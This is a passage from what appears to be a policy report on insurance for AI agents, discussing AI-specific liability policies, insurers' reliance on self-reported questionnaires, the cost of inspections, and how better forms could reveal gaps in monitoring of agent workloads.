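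Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Cowbell launched one in November for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 that can pay when an AI model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This kind of policy gives an investigator a useful starting point because someone has to measure the model before anything goes wrong.

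AIUC, a start-up, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a security and reliability standard for AI agents. In August the programming company Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to receive AIUC-1 certification, which comes with insurance from Lloyd's (Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). An examiner would need to check the certificate's scope and dates, as with any audit report, and find out whether the insurance depends on Lovable keeping the same controls.

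It is still hard to judge how insurers treat claims under such policies. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in July that disputes over agents "may already be forming". Insurers and policyholders often settle privately, so the number of lawsuits would be a poor measure of how many claims insurers have refused.

### Whether insurers will check safeguards well

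Supporters of AI insurance hope that insurers will verify safeguards because their own money is at risk. The consultant Neely (2026) writes in *AIUC $40m*, "The premium becomes the audit." American insurers have inspected steam boilers since the 1860s, which is a good precedent. An insurer that charges more for weak monitoring, or refuses coverage because of it, gives a developer a reason to improve before an incident.

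But many cyber insurers have relied on what applicants tell them. Cottage got its policy after ticking "Yes" on a form. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined more than 235 American cyber policies and found that even long security questionnaires had gaps, with few questions about the security of applicants' suppliers. Lawton (2022) reported in *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* that Travelers' lawsuit against ICS could change how insurers treat such answers. Insurers have since used automated scans more, but these mostly examine systems that face the internet, so a scan of Alder's website would not have revealed the 200 unmonitored workloads.

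Questionnaires still have some value. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, compared clients' answers with their later claims and found that some controls were associated with fewer incidents. Multi-factor authentication helped mainly when companies used it for all important access, which is a good reason for insurers to ask about "all" agent activity. The answers must have been reasonably accurate for such patterns to appear, although the study also helped Marsh advise its clients.

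Cost is a large part of the problem. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, a proper inspection costs $20,000, and 5% of policyholders make a claim each year. Inspecting everyone beforehand would cost $20 million, while investigating only the 50 claims would cost $1 million. For advanced AI the difference could be much larger, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit would cost at least $300,000, almost a third of the limit on ICS's policy. An insurer covering a leading developer for hundreds of millions of dollars could justify that expense much more easily than one covering a small business.

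This gives insurers a reason to accept a doubtful answer, collect the premium and investigate only after a loss. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to check applicants' answers is costly for both sides. The policyholder may learn that it has no cover only when it needs the money. By then the insurer has a financial interest in finding a fault and, like the payment-card investigators, already knows that something went wrong. A refusal to pay is therefore not neutral evidence that a safeguard was missing, and an investigator should ask for the forensic findings behind it.

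Companies that sell alternatives to questionnaires have their own commercial interests. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident, because ordinary security controls would not be expected to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

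The bigger obstacle may be that insurers avoid the risk altogether, since an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect a developer's monitor. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government interventions to build a stronger market. Insurers that offer cover could easily improve their forms by asking how many workloads the company runs and how many it monitors, and by requiring a dated export from both systems. Alder would then have had to report that it monitored 800 of 1,000 workloads, and its insurer could have priced the gap or told Alder to close it.
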